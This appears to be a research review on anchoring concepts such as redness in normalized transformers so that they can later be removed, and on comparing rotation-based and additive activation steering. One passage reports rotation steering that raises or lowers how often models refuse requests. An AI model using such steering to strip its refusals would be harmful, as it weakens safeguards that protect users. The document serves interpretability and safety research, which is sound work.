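An error of 0.343, close to the average of 1/3 over random colors, is weak evidence that the network maps red to a random color. A trained network maps pure red to one particular color, and the error depends on which one. It would be 1 for cyan, about 0.08 for orange, and exactly 1/3 for black.

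Fraser and Wielopolski also deleted a concept that needs two dimensions. They confined vibrant colors to a plane and ablated both of its dimensions, this time intending to remove cyan along with red. Errors rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and stayed at zero for black, gray and white.

### How much depends on choosing the best run

The results for individual colors come from selected models. For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks that differed only in their random seed. They compared the networks on selectivity (the R² described above), reconstruction error and how well the states matched the intended layout, and kept those that no other network beat on every criterion. From these, they chose the network with the highest selectivity.

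The choice of run matters little for suppression, where the average run scored 0.95 and the chosen one 0.99. It matters a lot for ablation, where the average was 0.86 ± 0.15 and *Experiment 2.9.1* shows scores from 0.06 to 0.985. The chosen run was the best of all 60. Someone who trained a single network could have ended up with one where ablation barely tracked redness.

Choosing the best of 60 runs is easy when each takes a minute or two, but it would be infeasible for a large language model, which a developer might train only once.

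Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variation to the rescaling of what remains after ablation. So in this experiment, the fixed length makes permanent removal less reliable. Fraser later reported that the variation disappears if one decides in advance where the deleted concept should go. This suggests the problem can be solved, but only by choosing a replacement as well as an anchor.

The selectivity score has two weaknesses. First, R² doesn't change if all errors shrink by the same factor, so a run that removes only a little red can still score well. The spread across runs therefore doesn't show how completely a typical run removed the concept. Second, Fraser and Wielopolski derived the squared relationship for suppression from the geometry, but for ablation they observed a cubic relationship, offered a tentative explanation, and then used the cube to score the runs.

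### Does anchoring need the sphere?

All of the paper's autoencoders use unit-length states, so its results can't separate the effect of the sphere from the effect of the anchor. Separating them would require training the same anchored autoencoder twice, once with unit-length states and once with states of any length, then removing red from both.

The project's earlier notebooks come fairly close to comparing a sphere with free lengths, but they compare an approximate sphere with an exact one. The first autoencoders had no rescaling layer, only a penalty that pushed lengths toward one. *Experiment 2.3* added the layer, and the reconstruction error fell roughly tenfold with a tenth of the training steps. The states also looked better organized. However, each version ran with one seed, and other things changed at the same time, including the strength and number of the length penalties.

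*Experiment 1.8* tried different combinations of the penalties in a network without the rescaling layer. It was designed to show how each penalty affects the arrangement of the states, not how well one can remove a concept afterwards. *Experiment 2.10* removed the length penalty but kept the layer, so the states still had length one. The network trained well, which suggests that the length penalty is unnecessary with the layer.

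The anchor term does not require a sphere, since 1 − cos(z, v) can be computed in an ordinary model with z of any length. The sphere probably helps most with the anti-subspace term. If lengths were free, a network could reduce this term by shrinking its states without turning them. For example, shrinking (0.6, 0.8) to (0.06, 0.08) cuts the squared first entry from 0.36 to 0.0036 but leaves the angle unchanged. On the sphere, the network can reduce the term only by turning its states away from the penalized dimension. Dividing each state by its length inside the loss would have the same effect in an ordinary model.

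Because the state has a fixed length, a well-anchored state also has only a small component outside the anchored direction. A decoder with large weights could still read a second copy of the concept from that component, so a good anchor doesn't prove that the concept is nowhere else. Checking this requires removing the anchored direction and testing what the model can still do.

### Anchoring red in a normalized transformer

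The 2026 experiment trained a simplified nGPT, with 64-dimensional hidden states of length one, on a small language of color equations such as "red + blue = purple". The model had to predict the answer to each equation. The vocabulary had 216 colors, made from six levels each of red, green and blue. Each color was a single token, and the training data contained no red, green or blue values, only which colors mix to make which others.

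Fraser also tested the control, which was trained without an anchor, by fitting a linear probe to its embeddings of all colors but one and using the probe to predict the red, green and blue values of the missing color. Repeated for every color, these predictions recovered the color cube. The transformer had learned how the colors relate to one another, and a linear probe could decode this structure from its unit-length states.

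But the cube wasn't lined up with the coordinate axes. All the colors were nearly at right angles to the first axis, as unrelated directions in 64 dimensions usually are. Normalization alone had not put red in a predictable place, and Fraser needed labelled colors and a probe to find it. This agrees with the earlier argument that a sphere has no preferred direction. Fraser had no ordinary transformer to compare with, so we can't tell from the control whether normalization made the cube easier or harder to find.

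For the anchored models, Fraser labelled whole equations, not individual tokens. These labels imitate those a developer might have for ordinary text, such as a note that a paragraph contains a lie somewhere. Equations containing pure red received the label 8% of the time, and equations with similar colors less often. About 0.12% of training lines had the label. Pure red accounted for 31% of these, and the ten reddest colors for 85%.

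The first version averaged the anchor term over all hidden states in a labelled equation. Red moved to the chosen axis, but when red was the first color, the states at the plus sign, the equals sign and the second color also turned toward the anchor. Other colors drifted the same way, even when they were in the first position. Adding the anti-subspace term separated the other colors from red again, but the states at the other positions in the equation were still pulled toward the anchor.

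The solution was to let the loss concentrate on the states that were already closest to the anchor. If d₁ to d_n are the distances 1 − h·v at the n positions in an equation, a soft minimum called mellowmax combines them as

−(1/ω) ln[(e^(−ωd₁) + … + e^(−ωd_n)) / n]

where ω controls how sharply it favors the smallest distance. Suppose one of five tokens is at a distance of 0.1 and the other four are at 0.9. An average gives each token 20% of the pull. With ω = 5, mellowmax gives the closest token 93%. Whichever token starts out slightly nearer to the anchor therefore receives more of the pull and moves nearer still.

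With this change, most of the alignment appeared at the red token itself. The method also worked when either of the two colors could trigger the label, so it can align the right token without position labels. Colors unlike red were about as unaligned with the axis as in the control. Only the gentlest setting of mellowmax kept the reddish colors properly graded in every run.

Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the model without an anchor in all versions. Linear probes could still recover the color cube about as well as before, although Fraser describes that comparison as noisy. Fraser fixed the plans for the experiments beforehand, and several of the hypotheses failed. A later test showed that the anchor's strength could stay constant during training, but the anti-subspace term still had to start strong and fade. When the same total amount of that term was spread evenly over training, the model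 lost the grading of colors.

This is good evidence that one can place a simple concept in a normalized transformer without hurting task performance much. Fraser has not yet published an intervention on the anchored model, so we don't know whether one can then remove the concept. *SCA2* lists suppression as a later stage, along with anchoring an operation such as addition.

Removing a concept may well be harder in a transformer than in the autoencoder, where everything has to pass through a single compressed state. In a transformer, attention or a later block can restore a concept after it has been suppressed. Anchoring red on a coordinate axis prevents unequal eigen learning rates from restoring it, but doesn't prevent attention or later blocks from doing so.

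### The case for anchoring only a few concepts

*SCA2* describes the goal as removal with "predictable efficacy and bounded side-effects", and contrasts this with gradient routing, a related method that controls which weights the labelled examples can change. The bound is exact for the hidden state, because suppression moves a state by its cosine with v, so a concept at a right angle to v doesn't move. The effect on the output also depends on the layers that follow. In the autoencoder, a decoder with one or two hidden layers was close enough to linear for the prediction to hold. A deep transformer could amplify a small change or dampen a large one, so developers would still have to measure the side effects.

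Fraser and Wielopolski propose anchoring only a few of a model's concepts. They note that researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, only a small fraction of which concern safety, and argue that fixing a handful of these should leave the rest of the model free to organize itself. The arithmetic supports this argument, since reserving one dimension takes up 20% of a five-dimensional state and 1.6% of a 64-dimensional one, but only 0.02% of a state with 4,096 dimensions. The anchored transformer's near-perfect accuracy is also encouraging, although it had only one anchor and an easy task.

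Training difficulty is probably a bigger obstacle than space. Each additional concept brings its own attractive and repulsive terms, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect these to make training difficult at some point, though they don't know when. They also expect concepts with more complicated shapes to need a larger share of labelled examples.

Defining the concept may be harder still. Red has an exact formula, which supplied the labels, the measure of similarity and the score for choosing the best run, but deception has no such formula. A developer could label passages by their source or with another model. Both experiments tolerated noisy labels, which suggests that this might be enough to place an anchor. To judge whether removal is selective, the developer would also need a way to tell which behaviors are close enough to deception that they should weaken with it, and which should survive,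 such as writing fiction or keeping a confidence.

*SCA2* begins with colors because if anchoring fails there, the cause is probably the method, whereas a failure in a language model could have many other causes. In the next planned test, the color transformer also has to judge whether an equation such as "red + blue = purple" is true. Fraser wants to find out whether suppression can stop the model from completing equations with red while leaving it able to check them. For a safety concept, this would correspond to a model that can recognize deception but can't produce it. The stages planned after that use small language models and then fine-tuned larger ones. The leading candidate for a concept to anchor in them is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them.

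## Steering by rotation and by addition in ordinary models

Other researchers steer ordinary transformers by turning a hidden state toward a concept while keeping its length unchanged. This imposes the sphere only during steering, whereas the anchored networks had it from the start of training. The experiments cover language models with up to 70 billion parameters and concepts such as truthfulness and toxicity, so they are the best available evidence on what steering by angle alone can do. They are only indirect evidence about nGPT, because all these models were trained without a fixed length for their hidden states.

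### What addition does to length

Adding a steering vector changes the length of a hidden state as well as its direction. For h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0.8, 0.6), adding 5v gives (7, 7), with length 9.9, while subtracting 5v gives (−1, 1), with length 1.4. The change in length depends on the steering strength and on how closely the state already aligns with v, so it differs from token to token. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) suggests that these uncontrolled changes in length may damage the text a model writes.

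But the next block receives a normalized copy of the state, so steering just before a normalization layer amounts to a rotation in the plane of the state h and the steering vector v, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering*. Addition can turn a state by any angle less than 180 degrees, while removing the component along v always leaves the state at 90 degrees to v. Within that plane, addition and rotation can differ only in how far they turn each token's state and in the length they leave it with, which affects how far later updates can turn it.

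### Rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen rotate every state in the same plane. They estimate a feature direction at each normalization layer by subtracting the average state for one set of texts from the average for a contrasting set. They use the estimate most similar to the others as the plane's first axis, b₁. For the second axis, b₂, they take the direction in which the estimates vary most between layers and remove its component along b₁.

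If p is the part of h that lies in this plane, the steered state at a target angle θ is

h′ = h − p + |p| (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

For example, let h = (3, 4, 12), with b₁ and b₂ along the first two coordinates. Then p has length 5, and h has length 13. A target of 0 degrees gives (5, 0, 12), and a target of 180 degrees gives (−5, 0, 12). Both vectors still have length 13. The third coordinate doesn't change, which protects features outside the plane but limits the method's strength. Even at 0 degrees, the cosine with b₁ rises only from 0.23 to 0.38, because most of the state lies outside the plane.

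This formula preserves length, although *Selective Steering* (2026) disputes this because the formula changes a state even at θ = 0. θ is the angle to reach, not the angle to turn by, so at θ = 0 the vector in the example, (3, 4, 12), becomes a different vector of the same length.

Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation after each normalization layer, so it changes each block's input but not the residual stream itself. They have to repeat the edit at every block, but later blocks can't dilute it. An adaptive version rotates only the states with a positive component along b₁.

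The rotation experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and mainly measured how readily a model refuses requests. Refusal rose and fell as the target angle moved around the circle. In five of six models, rotating in a random plane had little or no effect, so the effect depends on which plane is used, not on rotation alone.

Vu and Nguyen measured side effects by running six benchmarks, cut down to 100 examples each, at every tenth degree of the circle. Adaptive rotation mostly preserved accuracy, except in Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. Tests this small could miss a modest loss, however. Without the adaptive rule, models with at least 7 billion parameters still wrote coherent text around the whole circle, while both 3-billion-parameter models often became incoherent. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference, since a smaller model may have to fit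 more features into the same plane. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't identify the interfering features.

### Rotation toward a prototype

Spherical Steering turns each state directly toward the concept. You and colleagues compute a prototype direction μ, the normalized difference between the average states for true and false answers. They then use SLERP, the interpolation that nGPT's update approximates, and restore the original length:

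h′ = |h| · SLERP(h/|h|, μ; t)

At t = 0 the state is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points exactly along μ. Unlike rotation in a fixed plane, this method can reach any cosine with the concept, but it does so by shrinking everything else in the state.

A gate sets t separately for each token. If c is the cosine between the state and μ, the gate first computes δ = −tanh(κc), which is positive when the state points away from truthfulness. Below a threshold β, t is 0. Above it,

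t = α (δ − β) / (1 − β)

with values capped between 0 and 1. Take κ = 20, β = 0.3 and α = 0.5. A state with a cosine of −0.05 gets t = 0.33, which turns it by about 31 degrees, to a cosine of 0.47. A state with a cosine of +0.05 stays unchanged. Small differences in the original angle can therefore decide whether the method acts at all.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Spherical Steering raised the average of three multiple-choice scores from 38.2% to 53.2%, compared with 40.5% for contrastive activation addition, the standard way of adding a steering vector. When the model wrote its own answers, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 48.2% to 54.6%, compared with 49.7% for addition. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Spherical Steering raised the combined score from 74.4% to 77.8%, while addition lowered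 it to 68.0%.

You et al. also compared rotation and addition without the gate. They measured damage by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the states of different tokens spread. At the same loss of effective rank, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation than with addition. This favors rotation, but it doesn't show that the fixed length is the reason, because the two operations also differ in how much they turn each token.

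Strong steering can make many answers true but uninformative, even when it preserves the activation's length. As α increased from 0.4 to 1.0 in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 49% to 97%, but the share of informative ones fell from 97% to 12%.

Steering three layers instead of one raised the share of informative answers from 63% to 93%, while truthfulness fell from 83% to 80%. With five layers, informativeness dropped back to 83%. Steering at several layers, suggested earlier for nGPT, can therefore help in an ordinary model too, although dilution may not be the reason.

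### Small steps on the sphere

A single prototype direction may suit some states better than others. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, let the direction depend on the current state. Riemannian geometry is the geometry of curved spaces, and their method, COBRAS, uses two of its standard operations on unit vectors:

exp_x(u) = cos|u| x + sin|u| u/|u|

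log_x(y) = (θ / sin θ) (y − (x·y)x)

The logarithmic map gives the direction from x toward y, with a length equal to the angle θ between them. The exponential map moves x along the sphere in that direction. COBRAS averages the directions toward stored examples of the desired behavior, subtracts the average direction toward undesired examples, and takes a small step. It then recomputes the direction from the new position, usually ten times, and restores the vector's original length.

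The weights in these averages come from a Schrödinger bridge, the random motion that carries the undesired examples to the desired ones while departing as little as possible from ordinary diffusion on the sphere. The total distance traveled is

T · s · g · θ₀

Here T is a chosen strength and θ₀ is the starting angle to the prototype. The factor s shrinks as a state becomes better aligned with the prototype, and the gate g shrinks when a prompt looks unlike the stored examples. A state at a right angle to the prototype has s = 0.5, so with T = 0.65 and g = 1 it moves about 29 degrees in total.

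Dalili and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. COBRAS had the highest combined score on TruthfulQA in all four. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it scored 68.1%, compared with 43.0% without steering. It also had the highest average win rates for helpfulness and cut toxicity by 41% to 54%.

The bridge seems to contribute little. Giving all stored examples equal weight lowered the TruthfulQA score only from 63.6% to 62.9% in the version with the gate. Removing s lowered it much more, to 34.3%, or to 50.4% when Dalili and colleagues also reduced T to keep the average step length the same.

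### Does the fixed length explain the gains?

The same study casts doubt on whether preserving length protects a model's abilities. Dalili and colleagues fitted each method on TruthfulQA and then tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The nearest-neighbor gate in the table weakens steering when a prompt's state lies far from the stored examples.

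| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Contrastive addition | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| COBRAS, no gate | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| Addition with nearest-neighbor gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| Spherical Steering with nearest-neighbor gate | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS with nearest-neighbor gate | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |

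Without a gate that recognizes unfamiliar prompts, the two methods that preserve length reduced the model's ability more than addition did. Spherical Steering has its own gate, but it checks only the angle to the prototype, and a mathematics problem can happen to have an angle that triggers steering. With the nearest-neighbor gate, the model kept nearly all of its ability under all three methods. Deciding when to steer mattered far more here than the geometry of the steering, although Dalili and colleagues didn't match the methods by angle, so the rotations may have been stronger.

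You and colleagues had found that Spherical Steering raised MMLU accuracy slightly, from 60.6% to 62.1%. They measured the likelihood that an instruction-tuned model assigned to given answers, whereas Dalili and colleagues had the base model write its answers after five worked examples. Errors have more chances to accumulate when a model writes its answers, which could explain part of the disagreement.

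Rotation's advantage over addition on TruthfulQA is also smaller in the later study. Addition scored higher than Spherical Steering in Mistral-7B (63.2% vs. 60.8%) and Qwen2.5-7B (67.7% vs. 61.4%), and about the same in Falcon-7B. Rotation scored clearly higher only in Llama-3.1-8B.

COBRAS performed better with spherical distances than with Euclidean ones. In the gated version, switching to Euclidean distances lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.1 points and cut GSM8K accuracy from 49.5% to 15.1%, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 61.6%. The GSM8K drop is weaker evidence for spherical distances than its size suggests, because the switch also changed the gate, which then let through more steering on mathematics problems.

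Rotation doesn't seem to capture the relations between concepts better either. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) compared steering vectors for 20 human values with a psychological theory that places compatible values close together on a circle. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation with the theory was 0.46 for contrastive addition and 0.40 for Spherical Steering. The paper represented each method by the average change it makes to a state. A rotation also shrinks the rest of the state, which may blur that average.

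### Concepts are read from direction

Aparin and Gaintseva ran a controlled study to separate angle from length. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, one Llama base model and one Gemma model. They used TruthfulQA to measure truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment.

For each model and dataset, Aparin and Gaintseva trained one linear probe on the raw hidden state, one on the state rescaled to length one, and one on the length alone. The table averages their accuracies over the four datasets. Its last two columns give the coefficient of variation of the lengths (the standard deviation divided by the mean) at the layer three quarters of the way through the model.

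| Model | Raw state | Unit state | Length only | Length variation, last prompt token | Length variation, generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% | 8.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
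| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% | 52.7% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% | 8.8% | 15.7% |

Rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any dataset, and length alone did little better than guessing. Using a simpler test, You et al. similarly found that the average lengths for true and false answers differed by less than 1% in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

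This result is less surprising in the Llama and Qwen models, where lengths at the last prompt token vary by only 6% to 9%, so rescaling hardly changes the relative positions of the states. Gemma is a better test because its lengths vary by more than half their mean, and rescaling still lowered its probe scores by only 0.4 points on average. The Gemma probes were weaker overall, but the results support the conclusion well for these concepts.

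This result may not hold for every concept. Truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment are all treated here as two-way distinctions, and a linear probe on length can only test whether longer states belong to one class. The probe would miss a concept that appears at medium lengths, or one whose strength varies with length.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites an experiment by Vardhan and Sai Teja in which changing the direction of activations at a fixed length affected behavior far more than comparable changes in length, and it reports results that agree. Some of this difference comes from the architecture, because the blocks read normalized copies of the residual stream. The experiment therefore shows that direction affects these models' behavior, but it can't show that length would have no effect in a model whose blocks could read it directly.

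### Why measurements of length disagree

Dalili and colleagues justify using a sphere by observing that activation lengths "concentrate tightly" at each layer, with coefficients of variation between 2.5% and 7.3% for their four main models. Aparin and Gaintseva found typical coefficients of about 10% to 15% in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, and much higher ones in Gemma.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of text and tokens. Dalili and colleagues measured only the last token of question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which are all short and similar in form. Aparin and Gaintseva used ten kinds of text, including news, stories and code. In the Llama-3.1-8B base model, they found that the variation at the last prompt token was 8.2% on TruthfulQA but 14.6% on general web text. The TruthfulQA figure is just above the 1.7% to 8.0% that Dalili and colleagues report for the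 same model after its third layer, so the two studies' results nearly agree when the text and tokens are similar.

Pooling all the tokens of a prompt gives far higher values, from 100% in Gemma to 479% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Llama and Qwen, the main cause is the first token, whose state can be extremely long because of outlier activations. One such token is enough to produce a high value. For example, if 99 states have length 10 and one has length 500, the coefficient of variation is 327%.

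The choice of layer also matters, because variation is lowest at the end of the network. Aparin and Gaintseva found 51% on TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-9B, while Dalili and colleagues measured only 5% to 13% in the later layers of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's architecture, which also normalizes the output of each block, probably explains the high values, but not why the two results differ so much. The models differ in size and training, and one study measured the last token of the prompt while the other measured the last token of the answer. Neither study isolates the cause.

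The disagreement is less serious for steering than it sounds, because all these methods keep each token's own vector length without assuming that tokens share one. nGPT's shared length is a much stronger constraint. Ordinary transformers don't come close to satisfying it, as their very long first-token vectors show.

### Six ways to steer toward the same concept

In their second set of experiments, Aparin and Gaintseva compared steering methods at equal angles. They steered the residual stream at three quarters of the model's depth, using the same concept direction v for every method. Let r be the length of the state h, and w the unit vector along the component of h orthogonal to v. The target γ is the cosine between the steered state and v.

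| Method | Steered state | Keeps the length | Same cosine for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αv | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling | r (h + αv) / \|h + αv\| | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αv, with α chosen per token | No | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | h turned toward v by a set angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a target | r (γv + √(1 − γ²) w) | Yes | Yes |
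| Rotation with scaled length | βr (γv + √(1 − γ²) w) | No, unless β = 1 | Yes |

Matched addition, which uses the coefficient formula given earlier, produces the same direction as rotation to a target, so any difference between the two must come from length. If the state starts at a right angle to the steering direction, matched addition to a cosine of 0.7 makes the state 40% longer and leaves its original content at full size. Rotation keeps the state's length the same and shrinks that content to 71% of its size.

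Aparin and Gaintseva measured damage with MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it rises as the model's predictions get worse. The two methods performed about equally at low targets. At high targets, rotation raised perplexity far more and reduced MMLU accuracy more than matched addition, which was usually much more stable. This is evidence against the belief that preserving an activation's length preserves the model's abilities.

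Length alone does not explain the other comparisons. Plain addition and addition with rescaling also differ only in length, yet they behaved very similarly when matched for average cosine. Rotation by a fixed angle and rescaled addition both preserve length, but rotation did much worse at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the distribution of angles over tokens matters as well. That can explain why rotation did worse, but not why length should matter in one pair of methods and hardly at all in another.

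The first token's long state vector may contribute. Adding a fixed vector barely turns a state of length 500, but rotating by a fixed angle turns it as much as any other state. If the model relies on the direction of the first token's state, rotating it could do disproportionate harm. Repeating the comparison without steering the first token would test this.

### When a longer state helps

The clearest evidence on length comes from the last method in the table, because β changes only the length. These are the average perplexities relative to the unsteered model:

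| Target cosine γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a target of 0.7, making the state 20% longer cut the increase in perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and it was the best setting in all 70 comparisons. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test anything above 1.2 times the original length, so a longer state might do better. In the largest model, the ratio also fell, from 453 to 282.

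The extra length makes the intervention fail less severely, but a model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is still badly damaged. If its normal perplexity is 10, it now predicts text about as well as a uniform guess among 835 tokens.

There is also probably little reason to steer that far. With β = 1, the average gain on the steering tasks was 6.0 points at a target of 0.3, 6.7 at 0.5 and only 3.5 at 0.7. Raising the target from 0.3 to 0.5 added 0.7 points but increased perplexity almost fivefold. In the range where steering is worthwhile, changing the length by 20% changed perplexity by about 1% or 2%.

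Plain addition can lengthen the state by more than 20%. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes what happens to an ordinary transformer's logits as the added vector v grows without limit. In a pre-norm model, the blocks receive normalized inputs, so their outputs stay bounded while the steered state keeps getting longer. In the limit, the blocks can't change the state's direction, so the final state points along v and the logits are the same for every prompt. Some extra length protects what the state already contains, but too much prevents the later layers from affecting the output.

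Another test rotated the rest of the state while keeping the state's length and its cosine with the concept fixed. A rotation of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by 22% to 23%. The harm was greatest along the directions in which states naturally vary most. The direction of the rest of a steered state therefore carries information that the model needs.

### What this suggests for nGPT

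An nGPT hidden state can't become 20% longer, so strong steering might damage nGPT more than an ordinary transformer. The results suggest that the fixed length should do little harm under moderate steering. They also suggest that forcing states onto a sphere wouldn't remove the concepts tested here, since probes found them just as well without the length. Neither result implies that nGPT's features are easier to find.

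The prediction about strong steering is uncertain because the blocks of an ordinary transformer learned to write into a residual stream whose length can vary, and fixing that length during an intervention creates a condition they weren't trained for. nGPT's blocks were trained with a fixed length throughout. They may have learned to keep context intact within the available space, but they could equally have learned to use that space so fully that strong steering does more harm.

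Steering to a given cosine may also have different effects in the two architectures. At nGPT's average eigen learning rates, about 30% of a steered component would remain after the last six of 24 layers if no block wrote it again. In an ordinary transformer whose residual stream grows like GPT-2 XL's, the component's share of the stream would fall to about 59% of its initial value over the last quarter of the layers. Steering to a cosine of 0.7 at the same relative depth could therefore be both less harmful and less effective in nGPT.

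Extra length helps only by making later updates turn the state less, so a researcher could recover much of the benefit by lowering nGPT's eigen learning rates. To imitate a 20% longer state, the researcher would lower α for the steered tokens only, from 0.25 to about 0.22 in the attention blocks after the intervention and from 0.37 to about 0.33 in the MLP blocks. The match is only approximate because in an ordinary transformer the advantage of extra length fades as later blocks add their outputs. If the lower values reduced perplexity at the same target cosine, that would mean the size of the updates limits strong steering, not the sphere itself.

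## What vector length and normalization layers do in ordinary models

Researchers can lengthen a steered state to limit the damage from steering, but ordinary transformers also learn to vary vector length during training. If these differences in length are useful, a model with fixed lengths needs a substitute or has to work without them. The evidence comes from ordinary transformers and small recurrent networks, so the conclusions about nGPT below are inferences from its equations.

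### Massive activations and attention sinks

In most large language models, a few tokens have massive activations, which are values in the hundreds or thousands in a handful of coordinates. These tokens, usually including the first one in the text, also tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention in many heads regardless of what the tokens mean.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two are connected in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes the huge values into the residual stream. They stay there until block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The block that writes them is an MLP, and its output at the affected coordinates is approximately

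λ(s·x)²

where x is the normalized input, s is a fixed unit vector and λ is very large. Only tokens that point strongly along s trigger the spike. The first token does so reliably because it can attend only to itself, which reduces attention to the same linear map for every text. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first.

Normalization makes tokens that share one very large entry almost identical. Suppose a token's state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size. RMSNorm scales the state to length 64, which turns the large entry into 63.9 and the others into about 0.06. A second token with the same large entry but unrelated values elsewhere has a cosine of 0.996 with the first. Attention can therefore give all such tokens nearly the same key, well separated from the keys of other tokens.

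Such a key is useful because attention weights must add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. A head with nothing to contribute can put its weight on a sink, whose value vector is usually short, so the head's output is small.

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models to test whether sinks can form without spikes. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of heads with a strong sink.

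| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Block outputs normalized too | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Block outputs normalized, inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Tanh function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Pre-norm with a gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

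Sinks persist without massive activations, and neither seems necessary for good predictions. The gate in the last row multiplies each channel of the attention output by a number computed from the current state. Because the gate can reduce a head's output directly, the model hardly uses sinks.

nGPT also normalizes its block outputs, so it could probably form sinks without massive activations. Its keys have length one anyway, and a sink needs only a distinctive key direction. A sink could also silence a single head, because nGPT leaves the length of value vectors free.

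But attention sinks can't shrink the output of nGPT's whole attention block to near zero, because that output always has length one. For the block to have no effect, the heads' combined output would have to be close to the current state. A researcher who looked only at the output's length could mistake this for a real contribution.

### Outliers that shrink the other components

Some outliers occur at the same coordinate in nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these residual sinks in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* and argue that they act as scale factors. RMSNorm divides every entry by the same number, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller. The learned gain then nearly erases the large entry itself. In one of their models, the outlier was at coordinate 304, where the gain fell as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 at most other coordinates.

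Let r be the outlier's size as a fraction of the state's length, g the largest gain, and εg the most that the outlier's own gain can be. Qiu and colleagues prove that the root mean square of the normalized vector is at most

g √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

When ε is negligible and g = 1, the limit is 0.8 for r = 0.6 and 0.31 for r = 0.95. The model can therefore change one coordinate to control how strongly the next block receives the rest of the vector, which normalization would otherwise fix.

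Qiu and colleagues tested this idea in models with 2 billion parameters. Training diverged when they capped the entries of the residual stream at 100. A cap of 1,000 let training finish but raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. They then added GatedNorm, a more direct way to rescale that multiplies each normalized entry by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the whole normalized vector. In a model that already had gated attention, GatedNorm cut the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. In a model with about 24 billion parameters, it raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8.

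Sun and colleagues found that replacing normalization with tanh did not harm performance, but Qiu and colleagues' tanh model reached a loss of 2.216, far worse than the 1.964 of their ordinary model. The learning rate may explain much of this difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at a peak rate of 0.0043, but their tanh model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues' standard rate was even lower, at 0.0003. Outliers may therefore matter most for keeping training stable at high learning rates. Models that have learned to use outliers still depend on them, since earlier studies found that clipping them after training severely harms performance.

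A normalized transformer could use an outlier in the same way. A unit-length state can have an entry of 0.95 at one coordinate, which leaves a length of 0.31 for the other coordinates combined. The outlier would not affect dot products with weight vectors that have a zero at that coordinate.

A strong outlier would do more harm in nGPT than in an ordinary transformer. In an ordinary transformer, the other components shrink only in the copy that a block reads and keep their size in the residual stream. In nGPT they shrink in the state itself, while each block's output still has length one. With α = 0.25, an attention output at right angles to the state adds a component of 0.25 and reduces the old content outside the outlier from 0.31 to 0.23, so the new output is larger than that content after one update. I therefore expect nGPT to use strong outliers sparingly, which fits the earlier finding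 that its dot products draw on many coordinates.

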